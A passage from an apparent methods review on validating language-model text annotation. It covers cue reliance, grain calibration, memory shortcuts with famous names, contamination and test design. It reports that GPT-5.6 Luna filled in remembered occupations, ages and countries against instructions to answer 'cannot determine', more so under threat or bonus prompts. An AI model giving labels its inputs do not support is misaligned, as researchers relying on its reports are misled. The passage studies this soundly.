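For the last row, the researchers used a regression to test whether a model's errors on a code varied with the speaker's refugee status, education, income, eldest child's sex and other characteristics. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce a significant result for about one code in 19. Two of ChatGPT's ten significant results barely passed that threshold, but six would also have passed a 1% threshold.

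If errors are random, a large enough sample still leads to the right conclusion. Errors that vary with the speaker can create a false finding, as in the example of the two parties' manifestos, because they become part of any comparison between groups:

measured difference = real difference + difference in net error

Net error here is the share of answers a model wrongly adds to a code minus the share it misses. Collecting more interviews only makes a false difference more likely to be statistically significant.

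ChatGPT's labels for "low educational ambition" hid a real difference and introduced a false one. In the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low ambition significantly more often than hosts, and the child's sex made no significant difference. In ChatGPT's labels, the difference between refugees and hosts disappeared, and parents appeared to have significantly lower ambitions for sons than for daughters. ChatGPT also distorted how common codes were relative to each other. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' labels, but about three times as common in ChatGPT's.

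The study doesn't identify what misled ChatGPT. The model saw only one exchange at a time and had no other information about the speaker, so the bias must have come through the text. Pita argues that ChatGPT was responding to surface features that vary with refugee status and the child's sex, not to those characteristics themselves. That may be right for refugee status, but the text sometimes stated the child's sex outright. In one published example, the interviewer asks about "your son".

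Some of the small classifiers may also have relied on cues, much like Tom, the imaginary coder with a word list, because the researchers built them from options such as word counts and sentence embeddings. The classifiers' advantage was that they had learned from these speakers which words went with which code, while ChatGPT had learned its associations from other people's writing.

The contrast between ten codes and one may also overstate the classifiers' advantage. The regressions covered 667 interviews, but the researchers had held out only 200 from training. Unless they used cross-validated predictions, the classifiers had been trained on the correct labels for most of the 667. The F1 scores don't have this problem, because they come from the held-out interviews. In the journal version, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) conclude more cautiously that training a classifier on expert labels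 "may be preferable" to using a language model.

### Splitting a category into clauses

These studies detect cues from wrong answers. Pita wants to know whether the right answers came from the definition, and proposes a procedure called grain calibration:

1. Give the model the whole codebook entry in one prompt and score its labels.
2. Split the category into the conditions that its theory sets, and split those into yes-or-no questions, called clauses, that the model can answer reliably.
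3. Put each clause to the model separately, and require it to quote the words in the text that support its answer.
4. Combine the answers into a label by a written rule.
5. Compare the two scores. If the clauses do worse, find the ones responsible, revise them and repeat.

The "grain" is how finely the researcher splits the category. A clause that is too coarse hides the same judgement as the whole prompt did, while clauses that are too fine become questions about language that have nothing to do with the theory.

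In Pita's original proposal, the rule in the fourth step is a logistic regression fitted to human labels. The researcher then checks its weights against the theory. For example, if the clause about taking a stance gets a weight near zero, then something other than stance is producing the labels. For authority, Pita uses a fixed logical rule with no weights:

authority = (D and (A1 or A2)) or A3

An invented comment reads, "The president was on every channel while that landlord put an old woman out in the snow. Disgusting." The last column of the table shows the effect of adding the sentence, "A president who allows that isn't fit for office."

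| Clause | Original comment | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| D: Does the text refer to an authority or the social order? | Yes, "the president" | Yes, "the president" |
| A1: Does it take a stance on obedience, deference or order? | No | No |
| A2: Does it judge a power-holder's conduct or fitness for power? | No | Yes, "isn't fit for office" |
| A3: Does it take a stance on hierarchy, tradition or order as values? | No | No |
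| Label | Not authority | Authority |

For the original comment, the rule gives (yes and (no or no)) or no, which is no. The comment names a powerful person and expresses moral outrage, but the outrage is about the landlord. With the added sentence, the rule gives (yes and (no or yes)) or no, which is yes. A model that treats outrage near a powerful person as a sign of authority would label both versions "authority". A comment that defends tradition (A3) also counts as authority, even if it names nobody in power.

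The recovery gap measures how much of the model's performance is lost when the clauses replace the whole prompt:

recovery gap = F1 with the whole prompt − F1 from the clauses and the rule

If the gap is close to zero, the conditions in the theory are enough to reproduce the model's performance. If it's large, Pita infers that the model's success with the whole prompt depends partly on something outside the theory. The gap can also be negative, which would mean the model answers the separate questions well but has trouble combining the answers by itself.

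### A Portuguese model and moral authority

In July 2026 Portugal released AMALIA, a publicly funded language model with nine billion parameters, built for European Portuguese. In *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, Pita (2026) tested whether AMALIA could label authority in 748 Reddit comments. The comments and their human labels came from an English dataset. Another language model translated the comments, and other models and a native speaker checked the translations.

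Pita first ran a pilot on 300 comments, then registered the predictions publicly and tested them on the other 448. In the registration, Pita defined a gap below 0.05 as closed and one of 0.10 or more as open. AMALIA's gap was clearly open with both Portuguese instructions (0.358, 95% confidence interval 0.287 to 0.434) and English ones (0.436, 95% confidence interval 0.358 to 0.511). Pita had also predicted a smaller gap with Portuguese instructions than with English ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

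Two larger models labelled the same comments with English instructions. These are the results for all 748:

| | F1, whole prompt | F1, clauses and rule | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA, Portuguese instructions | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| AMALIA, English instructions | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

With Portuguese instructions, AMALIA came within six points of the larger models on the whole prompt, but the clauses recovered only about half of its score. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, lost almost none of its score. Pita concludes that the problem lies in AMALIA, not in the translation or the category, and that much of AMALIA's agreement with people comes from surface cues.

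To identify the cues, Pita looked at 46 comments in the main test that AMALIA had labelled "authority" but no human coder had. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read each comment, one instructed to be charitable to AMALIA and the other to be sceptical. A third pass settled their disagreements.

| Apparent basis of the wrong label | Comments |
|---|---|
| General moral outrage | 14 |
| An authority figure in the text | 10 |
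| A concern with equality that resembles authority | 8 |
| Nothing identifiable | 4 |
| A defensible reading of the comment | 10 |

Of the 46 errors, 36 (78%) seemed to have no proper basis in the definition. In 54% of the comments with errors, the quotations AMALIA gave to support its clause answers were at best partly grounded in the text.

The pilot provides further evidence. Pita included extra clauses for diagnosis and left them out of the rule. One of them asks whether the text is about equality, and AMALIA's answer to it predicted its whole-prompt label for authority about as strongly as its answers to the clauses that define authority. We'd expect this result from a model that confuses equality with authority.

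### Whether the gap comes from cues

Another explanation for AMALIA's gap is that it was bad at answering the clauses. A text meets clause D if it merely refers to an authority or the social order, and Pita wrote the clause broadly to cover police, parents, God, laws and "the system". About half of the comments had a positive label for authority, and nearly all of those should get a "yes" on D. But AMALIA answered "yes" on only 17.9% of the 448 comments when the instructions were in Portuguese and 12.3% when they were in English.

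We can work out how much damage this does. Suppose half the comments are positive and A3 never applies. If D is "yes" on 17.9% of comments, the rule can find at most 36% of the positive ones (17.9 / 50). Even with no false positives, F1 would then be

2 × 1 × 0.358 / (1 + 0.358) = 0.53

With English instructions, the ceiling would be 0.39. The true ceilings are higher if A3 rescued some comments, but failures on the easiest clause could explain much of the gap.

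These failures are also odd if AMALIA relies on cues, because an authority figure in the text is supposedly one of those cues. A model that labels a comment "authority" because the comment mentions a president should easily be able to say that it mentions an authority. AMALIA may have had trouble with the form of the question. Pita accepts that the clauses were too fine-grained for a model of this size, and notes that nobody has yet tried revising them for AMALIA.

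AMALIA's agreement with people was also less impressive than it looks. Half of the 748 comments were positive, so a program that answered "authority" every time would find all the positives and be right half the time, for an F1 of 0.667. AMALIA scored 0.711 with Portuguese instructions, barely better than this program, and 0.654 with English ones, slightly worse. The larger models did better, but not by much. AMALIA got so many labels wrong that it's hard to say it reached the right labels for the wrong reasons.

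The error analysis has a related weakness. Finding cues behind 78% of AMALIA's errors doesn't show that cues are behind most of its correct labels. A model that usually applies the definition but occasionally uses a cue would make most of its errors on comments where the cue misleads. The panel also read 15 comments that AMALIA had correctly rejected, and judged that 14 of the rejections followed the definition. But nobody reviewed the comments it had correctly labelled "authority", which would have been the most useful ones to read.

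The two readers agreed on only 63% of the texts before the third pass. Since they were the same model with different instructions, they may also have made the same mistakes. Pita reports that among the 25 errors on which they agreed, the share attributed to cues rose to 88%, so the result doesn't depend on how the third pass settled the rest. However, it still relies on Claude's reading of the category, which no human coders checked.

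### What a closed gap shows

GPT-OSS-120B's small gap is weaker evidence of definition adherence than it seems. Two sets of labels can have the same F1 and still differ on many texts. Suppose 50 of 100 comments are positive. The whole prompt finds 40 of them and wrongly adds 10 others, and so do the clauses:

F1 = 2 × 40 / (2 × 40 + 10 + 10) = 0.80

The recovery gap is zero, but the two methods may have missed different positive comments and labeled different negative comments as positive. If so, they disagree on 20 positive and 20 negative comments, 40% of the total, and the model can't have been following the rule when it answered the whole prompt.

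Pita similarly argues in one passage that a gap near zero shows only that the model can measure the category when someone spells out the conditions. That reading is correct, but elsewhere Pita accepts equal scores as a sign that the whole prompt follows the theory. The study does not report comparing GPT-OSS's two sets of labels text by text, although the published data should make this easy.

GPT-OSS also had an advantage over AMALIA, for which nobody had tuned anything. Pita had revised the clauses and the whole prompt over seven rounds, checking them against the human labels on the English comments. GPT-OSS and Llama were the two best models in that work, and GPT-OSS ended with a gap of 0.000 on the English comments. The Portuguese comments are translations of those comments, so the result of 0.028 shows that the clauses still work after translation but doesn't test them on new material.

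A model could even answer the clauses from surface cues. Clause A2 is about whether a text judges someone's fitness for power, and a model could often answer it correctly from angry words near a title. Splitting the category into clauses makes such cues easier to find, because a researcher can check each answer against its quotation, but it doesn't prevent the model from using them.

An open gap can also have causes other than surface cues. A model that had memorised the labels of the Reddit comments could do well on the whole prompt and badly on clauses it had never seen. A prior concept of authority that differed from the theory could have the same effect. Pita acknowledges that the gap doesn't identify the shortcut, and relies on the error analysis to identify it.

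### Whether human coders would pass

These studies depend on human labels, and it isn't clear that the human coders applied the definition themselves. The coders were unanimous on only 57 of the 374 comments labeled positive for authority. Some of them may have reacted to outrage near a mention of a powerful person, as AMALIA apparently did. People and GPT-4 shared a mistake of this kind when they judged speed-dating transcripts.

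About a quarter of the rows in the published dataset were duplicates, so a majority vote counted some coders twice. When Pita removed the duplicates, the number of positive labels for authority fell from 1,063 to 663. The Claude panel also reread the 46 comments that every coder had rejected and found authority present in two and arguable in another twelve.

The same question applies to the interviews from Bangladesh. The sociologists' labels were the standard for measuring errors. If the sociologists had read refugees' answers differently from hosts' answers, the regressions would have counted a model without that bias as biased. The small classifiers, trained on the sociologists' labels, would have learned the bias too. Their results show that they reproduced the sociologists' judgements evenly across groups, which is valuable if the sociologists were right.

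Pita suggests that grain calibration could test human coders. If their labels depart from the rule mainly on the clauses that the theory treats as decisive, the coders may have followed a cue. But the same pattern would appear if those clauses were wrong, so Pita requires independent reasons to trust them. Fitting the rule to human labels, as in the original proposal, makes this harder because, if the coders follow a cue, the regression gives the most weight to whichever clause comes closest to that cue.

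A direct test would have trained coders answer the four clauses for each comment, then compare the label the rule gives with their own overall label. No one seems to have done this for authority. If coders who understand the category had a recovery gap of 0.02, AMALIA's 0.35 would be a serious failure, either in using the definition or in answering the clauses. If their gap were 0.25, the more likely problem would be that the rule leaves out something people correctly recognise as an appeal to authority, or that the coders rely on cues of their own.

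## Facts remembered about the people a text names

If a text names someone famous, a model can take its label from facts about that person that, unlike surface cues, appear nowhere in the text. Suppose a codebook asks for the occupation given in the sentence "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". A model may answer "entertainment" because its training data described Sheryl Crow as a singer. This memory shortcut doesn't require leaked test items, only training data about the person, so it can affect even texts written yesterday.

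### True labels that the text doesn't support

The label "entertainment" is true of the singer, which makes the mistake easy to miss. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wenchang Wang and Yue Song therefore ask two separate questions about a label: whether the text supports it, and whether it is true of the person with that name. The garden sentence comes from their study, and the other two in this table are invented:

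| | True of the singer | Not true of the singer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the text | "Sheryl Crow played her hits in Denver": entertainment | "Sheryl Crow is a plumber in Winnipeg": manual trade |
| Not supported by the text | The garden sentence: entertainment (a memory shortcut) | The garden sentence: sport (a fabrication) |

If the labels should record what the text states or implies, both labels in the top row are right and both in the bottom row are wrong. But a researcher who checked them against Wikipedia would accept the left column and reject the right one. The plumber's label would count as an error, although she may only share the singer's name, and the label produced by the memory shortcut would count as correct. Comparing the labels with human reference labels may not reveal the problem either, because a coder who recognises the name can add the same fact from memory.

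Memory shortcuts can also create false differences between groups, since they affect only people the model recognises. Suppose 60% of reports about famous people mention the person's occupation, and so do 60% of reports about unknown people. If a model fills in the occupation from memory in a quarter of the remaining reports about famous people, the measured rate for famous people rises to 70% (60 + 0.25 × 40), while the rate for unknown people stays at 60%. The researcher would wrongly conclude that journalists describe famous people more fully.

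### Plumbers with famous names

Wang and Song selected 995 public figures from the most-viewed biographies on English Wikipedia. They paired each figure with up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed by a single edit, and an unrelated invented name that suggested the same region and gender.

The famous name and its controls then appeared in identical short texts. Some texts contradicted the known facts about the famous person, such as by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others conveyed the same details indirectly, through a birth year and a job fixing leaking pipes. The rest omitted these facts and mentioned only something like joining a community choir. The models were instructed to use only what was stated or clearly implied in the text, and otherwise to answer "cannot determine". Any difference in answers between a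 famous name and its controls should therefore come from what the model knew about the famous person.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in October 2026. In a separate check, the models recognised 93% to 99% of the figures. To avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones, the researchers explored the results for 300 figures, settled on ten comparisons and how to analyse them, then ran them once on the other 695. Of the 30 predictions for the three models, 29 were correct, although at least ten of these were predictions that Claude would show no effect.

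When the text contradicted the known facts, no model gave a remembered label. When the text didn't give these facts, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did with invented names, their age bracket 14.9 points more often, and their country 6.8 points more often. The figures for the 695 held-out people were almost as high, at 16.3, 13.8 and 6.2 points. Claude and Gemini answered "cannot determine" every time, although they could recall facts about nearly all of the same people.

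Sharing only a first name or a surname with a famous person had no effect on GPT's labels, so the model was evidently responding to the particular person. It supplied occupations more often for musicians (26.5 points) and politicians (23.6) than for people in film and television (13.9). The effect was larger for people who had attracted attention throughout the year (30.7) than for those who had attracted it for a single month (7.3).

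GPT gave 359 specific labels to famous names in the texts that did not state the answer, and 354 of them (98.6%) were true. A check against outside facts would therefore have wrongly ranked GPT first, with credit for 354 answers. Claude and Gemini would have got no credit, even though they followed the instructions perfectly.

It's debatable how serious GPT's mistake was. Most readers assume that "Sheryl Crow" means the singer, and the name arguably makes her occupation clear. Wang and Song didn't give the task to people, so nobody knows how often human coders would make the same mistake. But GPT's stated reason for its label on the garden sentence was that the text identified Crow as an entertainer, which it didn't.

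The zero for contradictory texts also has two possible explanations. The models may have relied on the text over their memory, or they may have treated a Sheryl Crow who is a plumber in Winnipeg as a different person from the singer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because none of its contradictory texts was unmistakably about the famous person. This matters for political texts, where a report can clearly identify a senator and still describe an unexpected vote.

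### Threats, reminders and masked names

A single extra sentence in the prompt made GPT's memory shortcuts more common. One version told the model to work fast. Another warned that experts would check its labels and that "annotators with low accuracy are removed from the project". A third promised a bonus for every specific label. The table shows how much more often GPT gave remembered facts for famous names than for invented ones, in percentage points:

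| Added to the prompt | Occupation | Age bracket | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Pressure to work fast | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Threat of removal | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Bonus for specific labels | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |

Claude and Gemini stayed at or below 0.1 points throughout. The bonus's effect is unsurprising, since it rewarded the model for ignoring the instruction about "cannot determine". The threat is more worrying because a researcher might add it in good faith. It requires accuracy but doesn't define it as agreement with the text, and 97.6% of the specific labels GPT gave under threat were true of the famous person.

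Two simple changes each reduced the shortcuts to zero. The first was a reminder that the person in the text might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. The second was name masking, which replaces the name with a placeholder. Neither reduced accuracy on occupation, age or country when the text provided the answer.

Gender was different. The texts indicated it through pronouns, and the reminder lowered GPT's accuracy on these texts from 85.9% to 77.7%. An increase in "cannot determine" answers apparently explains less than half of that drop. With masked names, all three models got every gender label right, probably because the pronouns were the only evidence left. When the text had no pronouns, all three models often guessed the gender from the first name, even if the name was invented, so Wang and Song didn't count gender as a memory shortcut.

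The reminder would also be false in most political datasets, because a news report that names the president usually does mean the president. Masking avoids this, but it is harder in real texts than in two-sentence stories. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, a study of how simulated voters react to messages, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) removed the names of Spain's three main party leaders from 1,075 of the leaders' own posts. But a post that speaks for the government still points to the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez. Using a keyword search, the researchers found that 46% of the posts were implausible under at least one leader's name. They left in other politicians' names because many posts would have made little sense without them.

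Sometimes there is no name to mask, as with the tweet from which GPT-4 identified Amy Coney Barrett in Törnberg's study.

### From occupations to political positions

The main experiment used short invented texts and facts with definite answers, and only one of the three models took the shortcut. Wang and Song list ideology among the attributes that nobody has yet tested this way. Their results give researchers a reason to check whether models label a politician's stance from memory, but don't show that they do.

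A model can pass the test on facts and still be influenced by a famous name when it makes a judgement. In another part of the study, the models rated job applicants' suitability for leadership from short notes. Gemini never supplied a remembered occupation in the test on facts, but when a note mentioned only hobbies, giving the applicant a famous name raised its average rating by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale, from a baseline of 1.08.

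Stance is more complicated than occupation because knowing who is speaking can legitimately help. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants". A left-wing party that says this probably means helping them, while a far-right party probably doesn't. The party is evidence if the codebook defines stance as what the speaker meant, but if it defines stance as only what the words express, the right label is "unclear".

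One experiment is the closest available test of whether models use remembered facts as a shortcut when they label stance, although it used the names of parties instead of people. It used 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, shown with the name of one of four parties or with no party name. Four models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3.1 70B, labelled each version as positive, negative or neutral about immigration. On average, naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. The effect persisted when the prompt told the models to ignore the party.

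Labels were most likely to change for statements that looked neutral without a party name. GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative when the Social Democrats' name was attached. This resembles what GPT-5.6 Luna did with silent texts. But the OpenAI models were more likely than people to change a positive label to neutral when the Freedom Party's name was attached. In those cases the party's reputation apparently outweighed some of the evidence in the text, which never happened with the plumbers.

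Human coders in the original experiment, which this one repeated, also used party names. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), Vallejo Vera and Driggers estimated that for a typical statement, the Greens' name made a "positive" label 22 points more likely among people and about 46 points more likely among models. So agreement between models and people could partly reflect a shared belief about the parties. On 200 statements about mostly less divisive subjects, the party names made no systematic difference. All four models are old, and current ones may be better at following the instruction to ignore the party.

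Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral towards the politician. Every model changed some of its labels when the name changed, and sentences naming far-right politicians tended to get more negative labels. Replacing the politicians with invented people of the same gender, age and country made the labels more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. This suggests that masking names can help models label sentiment in real political texts, at least when the codebook doesn't depend on who the person is.

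A larger audit seems at first to contradict the finding that models follow clear evidence. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, put 984 politicians' names into sentences whose wording already settled the label, such as one about undisclosed business ties. Names still affected the answers of 16 open models, and right-wing politicians did worse on average. But the audit measured changes in the probabilities of the labels, using this score:

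score = (result for this name − average over all names) / standard deviation over all names

Suppose a sentence gets an average result of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.001. A politician whose name lowers it to 0.979 gets a score of −1, even though the label is the same for every politician. So the lowest average score for any politician, −0.87 for Donald Trump, doesn't measure how many labels changed. Wang and Song counted only changed labels, so both results can be true.

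A name can also affect a label without any remembered facts. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models whether news articles leaned left or right, and changed only the name of the outlet. The labels moved towards the outlet's known leaning, most often for articles without a strong slant. Invented outlets with political-sounding names had a similar effect. Those names worked as surface cues, since there were no facts about the outlets to remember.

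Models also appear able to judge ideology without being given names. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) asked models to place texts on political scales without naming the author. The texts included 900 tweets that members of the US Congress had posted after GPT-4's training data ended. The best models' estimates correlated at more than 0.90 with benchmarks based on human ratings or votes in Congress. The models may have recognised some authors from what they wrote, but that is unlikely to explain such a close match across so many tweets.

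But they may have relied partly on the topic. *Media Bias Detector*, a project that uses language models to analyse news coverage, reported in 2025 that its model associated climate change with Democrats and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argued. Hiding the names would not remove that association.

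## Designing an evaluation that separates the explanations

Showing that a model's labels are good enough for a study requires different evidence from showing that the model applies the codebook's definition.

To show that the labels are usable, a researcher needs expert labels for a random sample of the texts in the study. Fang and colleagues advise choosing the required level of agreement in advance, based on what the study will do with the labels. They also recommend sampling enough texts from each group the study will compare, such as each period or source. For this purpose, it doesn't matter why the labels are right. A statistical correction can remove the remaining average error.

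A random sample can show how accurately the model labels the whole collection, but it is much weaker evidence that the model applies the definition, because all the explanations predict the same label for most ordinary texts. To test whether the model applies the definition, the researcher has to choose texts or definitions for which the explanations predict different labels. The result can't replace the random sample, because a model that gets 60% of deliberately difficult items right may still get 95% of the whole collection right.

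### What each explanation predicts

The table covers six changes a researcher could make to a test. In "New labels on old texts", coders relabel texts whose original labels are public. In "Missing evidence", the researcher removes the fact that decides the label and allows the answer "can't tell". Each row describes a model to which only one explanation applies.

| | New texts | New labels on old texts | Altered definition | Invented category | Diagnostic items | Missing evidence |
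|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item contamination | Accuracy falls | Sides with the old labels | Keeps the old labels | Guesses | Gives edited texts their old label | Gives the old label |
| Task overlap | Accuracy holds | Follows learned coding habits | Keeps those habits | Succeeds only if it learned to use codebooks | Fails where the codebooks differ | Gives the usual label |
| Prior concept | Accuracy holds | Follows the ordinary meaning | Keeps the ordinary meaning | Guesses | Fails where the definition is unusual | Assumes a typical case |
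| Surface cues | Accuracy holds if the cues do | Follows the cues | Keeps following the cues | Guesses | Gives both versions the same label | Labels from the remaining cues |
| Memory shortcut | Accuracy falls for unfamiliar names | Follows remembered facts | Depends on the facts involved | Guesses | Misses edits that contradict memory | Supplies the remembered fact |
| Definition adherence | Accuracy holds | Follows the definition | Follows the change | Succeeds | Gets both versions right | Answers "can't tell" |

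No single test separates all six explanations. Testing on new texts can reveal whether the original items leaked into the training data, but it can't distinguish a model that follows the given definition from one that already had a good concept of the category. Altering the definition can distinguish those two, but a model that fails this test could be relying on almost anything other than the definition.

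New labels on old texts are informative only where they differ from the published ones. If coders relabel 200 reports and change 30 labels, a model that has memorized the published labels will match them on most of those 30. But so will a good annotator if the published labels were better. Experts therefore need to judge which label fits the codebook, without knowing which one was published.

### New texts of equal difficulty

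A model can't have memorised a report written after its training ended, but new reports may be harder than old ones or differ in other ways. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes this problem for recreated image benchmarks. Splitting the reports by date makes it worse. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that a program may be able to tell texts from before a cutoff from those after it without using the language model.

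In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) suspected that models had memorised parts of GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, so they had people write 1,205 new problems without help from a language model. They matched the new problems to the old ones on the estimated number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

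They then checked whether the new problems matched the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two older models, whose training data predated GSM8K's publication, did about equally well on both sets, although this is weak evidence because both were bad at maths.

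Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of 2024 scored about the same on both sets. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. So a gap between old and new items can show that a score was inflated, but it doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the ability.

For news reports, a researcher could match the two sets on length, outlet, type of event and the share of reports in each category. Both sets also need the same filter, so if the old set contains only reports on which two coders agreed, the new one should too. The researcher can then train a simple classifier to tell the sets apart. It will probably succeed by using the names of new politicians, so the researcher should check whether it still succeeds with names and dates masked.

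Another option is to test the model on reports that the original project never coded, drawn from the same period as the ones it did. The model may have trained on these texts, but there are no published labels for it to have memorized, and the reports' language and events are similar to those in the coded set.

Rewording an old test is not enough to rule out that a model learned its answers in training. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that training on reworded GSM8K test problems raised Llama 2's score from 28.7 to 95.3.

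New test items need to stay private. Zhang and colleagues didn't publish theirs at first, and they withheld some from the models because testing a commercial model means sending its developer the questions. Researchers testing annotation should send texts without their reference labels, keep the altered codebook unpublished, and save some items for testing the next model.

### Pairs that differ in a few words

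*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to build diagnostic items. Experts list the distinctions that matter for a category, draw random texts from the test set, and make small edits that change the correct label. A text and its edited versions form a contrast set.

Suppose a codebook excludes gatherings at which the participants are violent but includes those at which the police attack peaceful participants. ACLED, the conflict and protest dataset, draws this distinction. A pair of reports could then read:

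- "Marchers attacked police outside the ministry." (Not a protest)
- "Police attacked marchers outside the ministry." (Protest)

Both contain the same words, so no word list can tell them apart.

A model gets credit for a contrast set only if it labels every version correctly. A model that gives both versions of each pair the same label gets half of the texts right but none of the pairs.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, including film reviews and arguments for or against a claim. For one argument, they changed a claim about whether pupils should wear uniforms into one about whether schools should ban them. People who hadn't written the edits also took some of the tests:

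| | Original texts | Edited texts | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Film reviews, people | 94.3% | 93.9% | Not reported |
| Arguments, RoBERTa | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Arguments, people | 91.5% | 90.3% | Not reported |

The models lost more accuracy on the edited texts than people did, so the texts weren't simply harder for everyone. Both models are very old, and their scores matter less now than the method. The method is also quick, since most edits took one to three minutes.

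Gardner and colleagues advise against using a particular model's errors to choose edits, because that would tailor the test to that model's quirks. They also warn that contrast sets can show that a model doesn't follow a definition but can't confirm that it does, because experts can't write every possible edit.

### Altered definitions and invented categories

Real codebooks are a good source of altered definitions. In Halterman and Keith's comparison, the Crowd Counting Consortium includes online protests and ACLED excludes them. Both rules are sensible, so coders can apply either one without suspecting a mistake.

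The altered definition has to contradict the model's prior concept, or the model can get the new labels right while ignoring the codebook. The researcher should therefore first have the model label the texts using only the word "protest", without a definition. If the model already leaves out online protests, the altered definition should include them.

The model may also have seen a published codebook in training. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks, for example by asking models to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. The models usually did worse, but their arithmetic was better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. A new combination of rules is therefore a stricter test than switching from ACLED's codebook to the Consortium's.

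Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had understood the changed rule by asking a much simpler question, such as which number comes next in base 9. An annotation study could similarly ask, "Under this codebook, can an event at which demonstrators throw stones be a protest?" If the model answers correctly but mislabels such events, it is failing to apply the rule rather than failing to understand it.

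Mishra and colleagues note that their audit, which gave each definition another category's name, didn't test whether models can learn new category boundaries. Adding an invented category does test this. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) added an invented subject called "Magic" to a classifier that sorts test questions by subject. Accuracy at identifying Magic questions rose from 0 to 94% once the prompt described the new categories. But the classifier presumably already had a concept of magic, and the description may have helped mainly by showing that "Magic" was an available answer.

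A better category cuts across familiar ones. Suppose a "norvel" is a public gathering on a road or bridge that the organisers announced at least a day ahead, whatever its purpose:

| | Meets both conditions | Fails one condition |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | Announced march along a main road: norvel | Spontaneous march along a main road: not a norvel |
| Not a protest | City marathon: norvel | Announced concert in a stadium: not a norvel |

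If the test has equal numbers of all four kinds of text, a model that treats "norvel" as another word for "protest" gets 50% right. The texts that aren't norvels should include both unannounced gatherings on roads and announced gatherings elsewhere, so that a model can't identify norvels by checking only the location or only whether the gathering was announced.

### Asking the model to write the texts

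Most of these tests need reference labels. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a method that doesn't need them. The method assumes that a model able to recognise a category should also be able to write texts that belong to it.

1. The model labels the original text.
2. For the back-translation check, it writes 100 passages that fit the label, on a similar topic, and then labels them. At least 90% should get the same label back.
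3. For the separation check, it writes passages for the other labels, which should differ in meaning from the first group. An embedding model measures the similarity.
4. The researcher accepts the original label if the original text is about as similar to the passages written for that label as those passages are to each other.

Hansen applied back-translation to five passages about finance, using Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" passed every time. On a five-point scale, the model labelled two of the passages "mostly negative". But when it wrote "mostly negative" passages, it gave only 5 to 7% of them that label. Back-translation can reveal this kind of problem before anyone pays for hand-labelling, as can the label-free tests that Halterman and Keith recommend.

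The separation check is less informative. Its threshold comes from repeating the same comparison with newly written passages, so about 95% of checks should pass even if the label makes no difference to what the model writes. All 55 checks that Hansen reports in detail for Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed, including those between "negative" and "mostly negative". A better check would require passages with different labels to be less similar to each other than passages with the same label.

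The final step also rejects many plausible labels. In a sample of financial news sentences, the model and all the human annotators agreed that 24 were positive, but the method accepted that label for only 16. It also accepted the label for three of the five sentences that the model called positive and every annotator called neutral. Hansen suggests that people missed some effects on share prices, which is possible, but the method can't show who was right.

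For definition adherence, the main problem is circularity, because the same misconception can affect both the passages a model writes and the labels it gives them. Suppose the codebook excludes riots from protests, but the model's prior concept of protest includes them. When asked to write about protests, the model may write about riots and then label those passages "protest". Hansen argues that a wrong label can go undetected only if errors in writing and labelling cancel out, and considers this highly unlikely, but in this example they cancel out because they have the same source. The researcher can avoid the circularity by having trained coders label the generated passages under the codebook.

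### An audit of "protest"

This example combines several of the tests. All of its numbers are invented.

A codebook defines a protest as a public gathering of at least three people who voice a grievance without violence. When the prompt contains only the word "protest", the models already exclude most violent demonstrations, so their prior concept roughly matches this definition. The altered codebook counts violent demonstrations as protests and is otherwise identical.

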